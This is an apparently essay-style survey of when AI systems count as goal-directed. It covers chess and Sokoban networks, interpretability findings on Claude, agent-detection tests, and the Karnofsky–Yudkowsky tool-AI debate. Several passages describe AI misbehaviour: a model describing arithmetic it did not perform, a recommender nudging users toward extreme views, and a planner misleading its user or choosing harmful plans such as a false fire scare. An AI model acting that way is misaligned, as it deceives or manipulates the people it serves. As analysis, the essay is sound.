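Amortised optimisation saves computation, but even with unlimited computing power it would only make the best possible use of its examples, whereas a direct optimiser would find the best possible response. Millidge's illustration was a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100. A model that had learned its training text perfectly would write what people today might imagine such a book to contain, because the text included no real one. In chess, a search program needs only the rules and enough time, but an amortised player has to see millions of games.

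A system that runs on stored results can still have a goal. Yudkowsky gave Ngo the example of a cat. Missing a mouse may cause small adjustments all over the cat's brain. On the next hunt, the adjusted parts respond at once, with no obvious search, but together they push towards catching the mouse, because failures to catch mice adjusted them. He granted that this makes it harder to find the consequentialist parts of a cat by looking for the parts that search. The cat is still goal-directed, since it swerves when the mouse does. A child's memorized times table is also a set of stored results, but they don't push her towards anything. Knowing that a system uses stored results is therefore little help in judging whether it has a goal, and one has to look at what the stored responses do when circumstances change.

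Many systems combine the two methods. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use a learned function to suggest promising moves and then search from those moves. Millidge thought that people combine the two methods as well.

### Chess without looking ahead

Chess is a hard test for stored results because moving one pawn can change the value of every other move. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine for many years, handles this by searching a vast number of possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to store the results of that search in a neural network.

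The researchers downloaded ten million games played by people on the website Lichess. For each position, they gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to predict the estimates. Their largest network had 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers). To play a game, the network predicts Stockfish's estimate for each legal move and makes the move with the highest one, without having been programmed to examine what might happen afterwards.

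In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which the paper describes as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memory can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. The researchers also ran a tournament to compare the network with other programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with search but can also play from its network alone.

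| Player | Programmed search? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, using only its preferences among moves | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, using only its estimates of positions | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. Under the usual rating formula, it would win about 9% of the points in a match between them. Leela gives a cleaner comparison because the same network can be rated with and without search, and search added at least 440 points. So the stored results are very useful, but in 2024 they did not replace the search that produced them.

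The phrase "without search" also needs some qualification. The network compares the scores of around 30 legal moves before one is played, so anyone who defines an optimiser by internal search could argue that it still searches a little, though only one move deep. In a test with smaller networks, one that picked a move directly solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles and one that scored every move solved 83.3%, although much of the difference seems to come from the second network having more training data.

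The network had a weakness in positions that it was winning easily. It was trained to score every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it would take three moves or five. When several moves tied for the top score, the network, which had no memory of its earlier moves, could start on one checkmate, switch to another, and risk a draw. A player who plans would pick one and finish it. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five scored above 99%. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from a search program, in the positions where following through on a plan mattered most.

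Later networks play better without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4, which won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100 while choosing each move in a single pass. But the best engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search on. These ratings use a different scale from those in the table.

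These results weaken the book-of-regulations argument without refuting it. A file of 270 million numbers, about a gigabyte in size, gives good instructions for far more positions than anyone could list. Counting situations is therefore a poor way to estimate how long a useful book must be. But the instructions are not perfect, and a computer had to search extensively to produce them.

### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

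So far this section has treated the trained network as a very compressed list of rules. That may be wrong, because the network might predict the results of search by doing some searching itself. Millidge raised this possibility in an essay for Conjecture but guessed that it would be difficult for the networks of the time, since most of them pass information through a fixed number of layers and can't loop or branch as a search program does.

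Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on a 15-layer Leela network with its external search turned off. The network had learned from the results of an earlier version's searches, so it was amortised in Millidge's sense. Leela keeps separate internal information for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares hold the information it uses. The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve but a weaker one couldn't.

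In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network's information about h4 shouldn't matter much if it plays the knight move only because such sacrifices often work, but should be crucial if it looks ahead to the rook move. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its internal activity for a single square, and pasted that activity into a run on the original board.

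Across the puzzles, interfering in the tenth layer with the square of the player's move after next cut the log-odds of the right answer by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect of only 0.55. The team also found a single connection that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. They then trained a small program to read the player's move after next from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the same method was used on an untrained network.

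Together these results are good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one. They don't show that it does so in every position, because Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that are hard to solve by rule of thumb. They also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they would have called search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined that question using 609 puzzles in which the network had an alternative line available. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it was considering both. The paper also found faint traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh (counting both players' moves), which seemed close to the limit. So Millidge's guess may have been partly right. Fifteen layers leave room for some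 look-ahead, but not for the deep search of an engine that can keep going as long as time allows.

Looking ahead does not guarantee that the network will play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Nearly half of these puzzles lead to a forced checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, and the researchers could read the later move from its activity with up to 79% accuracy.

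The final layers had apparently favoured safer moves. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted its activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7% of the solutions. They also found that the training target for these positions would have put 93.1% of the weight on the right move. Their explanation is that caution works in most training positions, so the network learned it as a habit and applies it even where its look-ahead has found a better move. They don't know exactly how the network implements the habit, and they did the causal tests on only one network. But if they are right, a single network can contain both look-ahead and something like a stored rule, and the rule sometimes overrides the look-ahead.

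All of these chess networks learned from a program that searches, so it's perhaps not very surprising that they copied some of the search along with its results. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in a network that had no such program to learn from. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck, because boxes can't be pulled. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no planning procedure. It learned by trial and error from rewards.

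The researchers looked for concepts inside the network that a planner would need, followed how plans formed from them, and found that altering the plans changed the network's behaviour. The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, and this ability appeared at the same point in training as the plans. Bush and colleagues say that the network's method strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the starting position and backwards from the goal at once. Someone who knew only that the network had been trained by trial and error, with rewards for good moves, might have assumed it was a bundle of habits, like the adjusted parts of the cat's brain.

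The same language model seems to use stored patterns for one task and planning for another. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the previous year. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The model did not use a complete table of sums or the method that children learn, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. Sandmann and colleagues cite a separate finding that networks can do arithmetic through collections of such rules of thumb instead of one general procedure.

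The Anthropic researchers also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had therefore chosen the ending first and then picked words that led to it. Nobody had programmed the model to plan rhymes. It had learned largely by predicting text one piece at a time, and choosing the ending first is a good way to predict poems. The study's methods capture only part of what the model computes, so the model may plan more than the researchers found, and its arithmetic may involve more than two sets of features.

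Knowing how a tool was made is therefore not enough to tell whether it searches. The people who trained Leela's network chose examples and a measure of error, and the network developed look-ahead because it reduced the error. But the look-ahead and plans that researchers have found in the chess and Sokoban networks concern only the game, as a chess engine's search does.

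## When an agent uses a tool, which of them pursues the goal?

A chess network that plans only as far as checkmate can still help someone who is planning to win a tournament's prize money. When a shopkeeper uses a calculator to price her lamps, only she seems to plan ahead. But the price she charges also depends on the calculator, so we need a reason to say that the goal is hers.

### The boundary argument

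One common argument depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A calculator on its own is a tool, but a shopkeeper and a calculator together are not, because the pair is trying to change something in the outside world. The calculator is the same in both cases, so becoming part of a goal-directed system doesn't give it a goal.

Someone who argues this way can still describe the calculator as an odd sort of agent that prefers to show 180 whenever the keys are 12 × 15. But that preference depends on the keys and concerns nothing beyond the display. It would be no use to anyone to add that the calculator has preferences about how many lamps the shop sells. (Some writers use the term "goal agnosticism" for a stricter version of this property.)

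The argument applies equally well to a single nerve cell in the shopkeeper's brain, which doesn't want a profit either. So it shows that a part can lack the goal of the whole, but it doesn't show that the goal belongs to the shopkeeper rather than to the shopkeeper and the tool together.

Replacing the tool and then the person helps show which of them pursues the goal. If the shopkeeper replaces the calculator with pencil and paper, she still ends up at £18, only more slowly. If she keeps the calculator but her brother takes over the shop and wants to clear the shelf, he will do the same sums but charge £15. The goal changes with the person, not the tool.

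Even so, a change to the calculator can change the price. If a fault makes it show 152 for 9 × 18, she will subtract the £72 that nine lamps cost her, get a profit of £80, and stay at £15, where she expects a profit of £84. We would naturally say she still wants the highest profit but has failed to get it. But saying so relies on knowing what she wants, so swapping parts is not a complete test.

### Is the calculator part of her mind?

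The boundary between a calculator and its user is less clear if the mind extends beyond the skull. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that some thinking takes place partly in the objects people use. On their view, anything in the world that does a job we would call cognitive if it happened in the head is part of the cognitive process.

Clark and Chalmers gave the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shapes instead, we would presumably count that as thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently.

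They also considered the objection that real thinking has to be portable, so a pocket calculator is only an add-on. They replied that what matters is reliable coupling. If a calculator is always there when its owner needs it, it is one of the resources she uses to deal with the world. She might lose it, but a brain also loses some abilities temporarily when its owner is asleep or drunk. On this view, a shopkeeper who always uses her pocket calculator to set prices has a mind that extends into the calculator.

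In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of its user's mind. Their best-known example suggests that even if the user and tool form one agent, it still makes sense to ask which of them pursues the goal. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition, looks up the museum's address in the notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers explain the walk by Otto's desire to go to the museum and his belief about where it is, and they hold that the belief is partly in the notebook.

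Clark and Chalmers place only Otto's belief about the address in his notebook. Their explanation doesn't require the notebook to share his desire to see the exhibition. They also describe a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks to the wrong place. The wrong entry is part of why he goes there, and it will be until he corrects it. Even if a notebook is part of a mind, it seems to be like whichever part of a healthy brain stores the address, and nobody thinks that part wants to see the exhibition.

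Clark and Chalmers note that a coupled system becomes less competent if someone removes its external part. This resembles the removal test that would count Filan's liver as optimising his bank balance. Such a test may help show what belongs to a system, but not which part determines the system's goal. The extended mind therefore gives us a reason to draw the boundary of an agent around both a person and a tool they rely on heavily, but it doesn't make the tool itself an agent.

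### Goals that come through the user

Some AI researchers hope to extend this arrangement to far more capable machines. In their ideal, sometimes called implicit consequentialism, the machine acts as its user would instruct it to, so all its goals come from the user. This would rule out mistakes in specifying the goals, since nobody would have to specify them.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, in an addition to its published text, did not count doing what the user wants as a goal, at least for a system that behaves in a goal-directed way only because it is looking at some other agent. A commenter asked why "do what this other agent likes" should not count as a goal, and suspected that the exception was an ad hoc fix to the definition. The author later broadly agreed and stopped describing such systems as "not goal-directed", but still thought it mattered whether a system pursues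 its own goal or somebody else's.

The commenter seems to have been right. Suppose the shopkeeper owns a machine that sets prices as she would want. When she decides to clear a shelf of lamps, it lowers their price, and when she changes her mind, it raises the price again. The machine is goal-directed because it tends to bring about what she wants in varied circumstances. The calculator is different because it responds only to the keys. If her finger slips, it multiplies the wrong numbers, regardless of what she wanted.

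Another difficulty is that the machine may itself be optimising, and some process of optimisation produced it. Its user will probably want it to do things she couldn't do herself, so it can't just carry out instructions she would have thought of. Suppose it writes advertisements for lamps by searching through thousands of drafts for the one she would approve of most. Although her approval is the standard, the machine does the searching, and it may choose a draft that flatters her but doesn't sell any lamps. Supporters of the idea aim for internal optimisation that reflects and amplifies the user's preferences, but designers would have to achieve this. It doesn't follow from the fact that the goals came through the user.

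### A utility function for a screwdriver

So far the argument has relied on intuitions about who wants what. It would be better to have a test, and the obvious one, whether a system maximises some utility function, is useless. For any device that turns inputs into outputs, we can define

*U*(input, output) = 1 if this is the output the device gives for that input, and 0 otherwise

We can describe even a simple object as perfectly maximising some function. A screwdriver maximises the transmission of any turning force someone applies to its handle. A rock maximises holding its molecules together while responding to forces as physics requires, and we can write similar functions for trousers and saucepans. These functions are correct, but we can't write them until we know what the object does, so they don't help us predict it. If the screwdriver's tip snaps off, we have to see what it does before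 we can write a new one.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives a better test. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts it with his physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett's examples include a stone, a thermostat and a computer that plays games. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws give us the path directly, so attributing a desire to the stone doesn't improve the prediction.

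For Dennett, we may attribute a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* requires that the goal help us predict behavior in new circumstances, so a table of moves at noughts and crosses fails this test when the rules change. People who fear that a machine told to fetch coffee will stop them switching it off are also making this kind of prediction. They can infer the behavior from the goal without having seen it.

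The same essay raises a problem for this test. An observer may attribute a goal to something only because she has no better way to predict its behavior. Someone who can name the weekday of any date seems brilliant until he explains how he does it. Before people understood natural selection, they credited living things to an intelligent designer, and the new theory let them make more detailed predictions, for instance about how fast species change. A child who knows nothing about electronics might likewise predict a calculator fairly well by supposing that it wants to give the right answer, but supposing that it shows the product of the numbers works just as well. A description that attributes a goal therefore has to be compared with the best description that doesn't.

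### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it tries to maximise. They begin with even odds between the two and apply Bayes' rule to the behaviour they observe:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

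P(behaviour | agent) is a weighted average of how likely the behaviour would be for an agent with each possible goal. The agents usually take the best available step towards their goal but sometimes take another. P(behaviour | device) is the same kind of average, taken over possible rules of response.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to what was in the square in front of it and to its own last move, which still allowed more than 100 trillion different rules.

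| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |

The triangle that took a detour still looked like an agent, because its balloon was hard to reach and a simple response rule would be unlikely to get it there. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents that change their goals.

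The triangle followed the walls because of the rule "turn when there is a wall in front". An onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid the walls, but that desire would explain nothing that the rule doesn't already explain.

Orseau and colleagues think the thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The part of AlphaGo that suggests moves is much easier to describe by a goal. It only responds to positions, but describing its responses would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

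The calculator could be classed as an agent or a device, depending on the list of goals. If the list contains only states of the shop, such as high profits or empty shelves, the device description predicts the display much better, because none of those goals implies that it will show exactly 180. If the list also contains "show the product of the numbers entered", both descriptions predict every display perfectly and are about equally long, so the calculator ends up near the thermostat. This goal resembles the screwdriver's utility function. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' method excludes most contrived goals by giving less weight to those that take longer to state, but this one is short.

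### Would it change its rule?

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a well-designed valve, but nobody would say that the rock is trying to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that a method like Orseau's might mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They also doubted that the method could work for a system with very few possible behaviours, because the descriptions of those behaviours are already as short as they can be.

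They proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing what to do) if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on their idea. The definition concerns how a system works, not whether it has experiences.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the other 10%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose someone moves the cheese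 so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If the mouse is an agent, it will change its rule and go left.

To make this exact, write *R* for the system's rule, and *m* and *m*′ for two ways in which the world might turn its actions into results. The test looks for a case in which

P(*R* | do(*m*)) ≠ P(*R* | do(*m*′))

where "do" means that an experimenter brings about the condition and holds everything else fixed. There is also a check on why the rule changed. If the system changed its rule for the sake of the results, the difference should disappear once its actions have no effect on anything. A similar check finds out what the system wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, it would stop caring how slippery the ice was, so it wants the position only as a means.

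Kenton and colleagues give a firm that sets its price to maximise profit as an example of an agent, so the shopkeeper should easily count as one. Suppose she learns that demand has fallen, and she will now sell only 8 lamps a week at £15 or 5 at £18. She enters 8 × 15 and 5 × 18, subtracts the cost of the lamps, and gets a profit of £56 at the lower price and £50 at the higher. She lowers the price to £15. If the council then fixed the price of lamps, so that her choice had no effect, she would stop doing the sums.

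The calculator fails the test because it turned 12 × 15 into 180 before times were hard and still does. The test requires the system to be aware of the change, and nobody told the calculator, but telling it would make no difference. It takes input only through its keys, and whatever the shopkeeper enters, it multiplies by the same rule as before. If someone tapes over the display, the shopkeeper soon stops pressing keys because the answers can no longer help her, but if a child keeps pressing them, the circuits keep working out products.

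The test is stricter than the older idea of goal-directedness as feedback. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a heater so that it cools the room when it is on. An existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room got cold, making the room colder. Although the thermostat responds to the temperature, it doesn't change its rule when the effect of its output changes, so by their definition it isn't an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, once training has ended and the rule is fixed. That would presumably include the part of AlphaGo that seemed so agent-like to Orseau and colleagues.

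This needn't be a contradiction. The thermostat steers the temperature as long as its heater works, and it's reasonable to call that "goal-directed". The shopkeeper can also adapt the rule itself, which the thermostat can't do. The calculator can't steer profit or adapt a rule for doing so.

### Adding the manufacturer

If the thermostat's designers had known about the altered heater, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

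The same reasoning applies to the calculator. Suppose a new law makes shop calculators useless unless they add 20% tax to every product. A calculator already on the counter will still show 180 for 12 × 15, but the manufacturer will hear of the law and bring out a model that shows 216. If we include the manufacturer in the system, the system's rule for which digits to show for each set of key presses adapts to how those digits affect sales, so the system passes the test.

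It passes because of the manufacturer, though, and the goal the test identifies is the manufacturer's sales, not the shopkeeper's profit. A hammer together with the toolmakers who improve it would pass too. Widening the boundary shows who does the adapting, but it doesn't make the object on the counter an optimiser. The wider boundary may well be the right one for a machine that people will go on redesigning or retraining.

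Leaving variables out of the model can also mislead. Kenton and colleagues warn that their method labels a variable as a decision only relative to the other variables in the model. If the model omits a real decision but includes its immediate effects, the method will label those effects as decisions. Suppose a model records what the calculator displays each week but not who presses the keys. The displays change when demand changes, and they would stop changing if they had no effect on prices, so the display looks like a decision aimed at profit. Once the model includes the key presses, the calculator's only role is to multiply. A model can misidentify a goal in the same way. If the shopkeeper wants the profit only to pay for her daughter's music lessons, a model that omits the lessons will label profit as what she wants for its own sake.

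Abel and colleagues would call this a kind of frame dependence, but it gives us less reason to call the choice of frame arbitrary. Adding the key presses gives a fuller account of the same events and shows why the earlier model went wrong.

### When the parts lack the goal

The boundary argument can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose one machine forecasts the profit from each possible price, and its makers care only about accuracy. A second machine charges whichever price has the highest forecast profit. The shop that uses both will pursue profit, even though neither machine has profit as its goal.

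Kenton and colleagues analyse a system of this type called actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action and tries to minimise (reward − prediction)². The actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues say that the actor and critic together try to influence the reward. They show that one plausible diagram of the system leaves the actor out as an agent and wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to do this. Their method identifies two agents with different goals, or one agent whose goal is the reward when the system is described more coarsely. Checking a system for a goal therefore requires checking its parts in combination as well as individually.

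Kenton and colleagues give another example that bears on machines whose goals come through their users, a program that recommends articles. Such a program can get more clicks by nudging people towards extreme opinions, which are easier to predict. Earlier researchers had suggested rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the predictions come from. If they come from records of how people responded to past recommendations, then a change in how recommendations affect people would change the predictions, and so the rule the program follows. By their test, the program would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though its designers had based its reward on a model of the users' original opinions.

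Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot with the same goal, represented by a utility function that only the human knows. Their method assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They consider this a mistake, caused by violating one of the method's assumptions, and hope to fix it. The mistake is understandable because the method distinguishes agents by their goals.

### How much does the goal help?

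MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the adaptation test because it gives only a yes or a no, and because someone must say which variables are part of the world's mechanism and which are ordinary inputs. They show that one can draw essentially the same model of a mouse with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and that one finds an agent with the test only in the version that has them. They return to Dennett's question of how much a goal helps us predict behaviour, and propose maximum entropy goal-directedness as a way to measure this.

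For a system that makes one choice *d* from *n* options in situation *s*, the measure is

MEG = max E[log π(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here π is a model of how a system with utility function *U* would behave, and E is the average over what the real system does. The term log(1/*n*) is the score of someone who guesses at random, so MEG is the improvement that comes from knowing the goal. The models have the form

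π(*d* | *s*) proportional to exp(β × expected *U* of *d* in *s*)

and we may choose whichever β predicts best. At β = 0 the model picks at random, and as β grows it becomes more and more certain to pick the best option. This allows for a system that pursues a goal but isn't very good at it. Subject to how well the system does, each model is as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing else about the system.

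In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. The average for random guessing is −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

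The same calculation applies to the shopkeeper's choice. Suppose that good and hard times are equally likely. In good times, a price of £18 earns her £6 more than a price of £15, and in hard times it earns her £6 less. If she always picks the better price, her MEG towards profit is 0.69, and if she picks it 80% of the time, it is 0.19. The size of the sums doesn't matter, because multiplying a utility function by a constant leaves MEG unchanged.

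The calculator influences profit through the shopkeeper, who reads its display and sets her price by it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards anything it has no influence on, but because the calculator has this influence, their proof doesn't show that its score is zero.

Suppose she knows her profit at £15 and is using the calculator to check £18. She enters 9 × 18 in good times and 5 × 18 in hard times. If the calculator can display only the true product or a figure that is wrong by 10 in the direction that would mislead her, the true product always leads her to the better price. In that model the calculator gets the maximum score because it behaves exactly as a profit-maximiser would.

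In a more realistic model, the display can show any whole number from 0 to 999. In good times, she will charge £18 if it shows 157 or more, so a machine that cared only about her profit would have no reason to show 162 instead of any of the other 842 numbers in that range. In hard times, she will stay at £15 if it shows any of the 97 numbers up to 96. We could therefore predict the machine's answer exactly if we knew it wanted to show the product, but could only narrow it down a little if we knew it wanted profit.

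| What the display can show | Supposed goal | MEG | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product, or a misleading figure | Shopkeeper's profit | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Any number from 0 to 999 | Shopkeeper's profit | 1.25 | 6.91 |
| Any number from 0 to 999 | Displaying the right product | 6.91 | 6.91 |

MacDermott and colleagues anticipate both results. They say that the score may depend on how finely we divide up the options. They also say that any system without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs if we allow enough utility functions, so a high score of that kind isn't very informative. Their remedy is to measure goal-directedness towards things other than the system's own actions. By that standard we should disregard the bottom row of the table, which leaves the calculator with a weak score for profit.

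That score seems to reflect how the shopkeeper uses correct answers, not anything the calculator does to help her. In an experiment on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues likewise found that a program's score for reaching its goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they enlarged the goal from one square to four. The easier a goal is to reach, the weaker success is as evidence that anything was aiming at it. Many different displays would have led the shopkeeper to the right price, so the calculator showing one of them is not much evidence that it wants to help.

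The adaptation test gives a different result for "displaying the right product". Suppose someone rewires the display so that each signal lights up the wrong digit. A system that was trying to display the right product, and knew about the rewiring, would change its signals to compensate. The calculator sends the same signals as before. So choosing a different utility function can raise the calculator's score on MacDermott's measure from low to perfect, but the calculator still fails Kenton's test.

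The two approaches also give different results if the shopkeeper gets muddled and starts to charge whichever price has the lower profit, so that correct answers reduce her profit. With only two possible displays, the calculator still has an MEG of 0.69 towards her profit, because the measure gives the same score to a system that minimises a utility function as to one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. But the calculator's score would then change from positive to negative, as if it had switched from helping her to harming her, even though the calculator itself had not changed.

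A machine whose goal was her profit, and which had information about the muddle, would have begun to show her false figures. Detecting this requires comparing the machine's behavior before and after the change. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure may not carry over to new circumstances. They suggest that applying it to deliberately altered situations might solve the problem, but leave this to future work.

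## Can a tool that produces plans be free of goals?

Karnofsky's "tool AI", which like Google Maps would display its best option and leave the choice to the user, would be much more useful than a calculator, because it would tell people what to do. He had sketched the design in a few lines of code, which amount to

report the action *a* for which *U*(prediction(*a*, *D*)) is highest

Here *U* scores outcomes by what the user asked for, *D* is a fixed set of data, and the prediction function estimates the outcome of each action.

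*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread that reproduces this part of his 2012 critique, gives his reasons for thinking that such a program wants nothing. He argued that neither the calculation nor the display is an instruction to maximise anything, so describing the program as "wanting" something is a category error, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user. Some people had objected that a planner would have to collect data, which is already a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and, if more would help, recommend collecting them and explain why. He granted that some routes to general AI might not allow a tool mode. For instance, a program that copied a human mind without anyone understanding it might have no separate step where a programmer could replace "do this" with "display this".

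### The 2012 exchange

Yudkowsky replied the same year. He thought the proposal sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English, and that it would look much more dangerous as mathematics. The design had four components that nobody knew how to build. They had to work out what the user wanted, model the world, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain the result. The explanation is harder than it looks. If a chess program tells someone to move a pawn and he asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user may have to trust that the protein will fold as predicted.

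A designer could try to fix this by scoring the program on how well the user understands its forecasts. Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show what might then go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program predicts that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. The forecast was accurate, and his death met his request at no expense. If the designer instead scores only how good the outcome is, the program may do best by giving the user false information that leads him to do the right thing. Yudkowsky claimed only that the instruction to "just make suggestions" leaves most of the difficult work undone, not that any particular failure was certain.

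Yudkowsky conceded that a planner of this kind might turn out to be the best design, and that one which couldn't rewrite itself would avoid some of the problems. But he denied that the idea was so obvious that his institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He pointed out that most software doesn't make suggestions. A car, for example, applies stability control without asking the driver's permission because asking would take too long. Karnofsky conceded that he had offered little formal precision, and he found it plausible that general AI would require a different approach from ordinary software.

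He tried to be more precise by imagining a tool version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only what its own sensors will report, using a vast mixture of programs whose inner workings nobody can interpret. It therefore has no list of effects on the world that a designer could display. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also works from limited inputs and doesn't think as its users do, yet programmers had made its results understandable. Neither persuaded the other about whether this success would carry over to a general planner.

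### Choosing the plan most likely to work

Much of that exchange was about whether a planner would mislead its user. A later argument is that the danger lies in the plans themselves, even if the planner is honest. It comes from *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue that the LessWrong writer Raemon paraphrased from a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all the plans that might cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Nobody has yet chosen a plan or acted on one.

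He claims that most plans that would work involve reasoning about consequences and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any difficult task, and that most of these plans acquire the resources in ways people would object to. It takes few words to specify "get resources" but a great many to specify everything people would not want damaged along the way. If he is right, a planner that selects a plan because it will work is likely to select one that uses harmful means, even if the planner only prints text.

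Suppose the shopkeeper asks a program how to sell 200 lamps before Christmas. The program finds five plans and estimates how likely each is to succeed and how much harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Chance of success | Harm | Success minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sign in the window | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Advertise in the local paper | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Sell online as well | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
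| Tell customers, falsely, that their old lamps may catch fire | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
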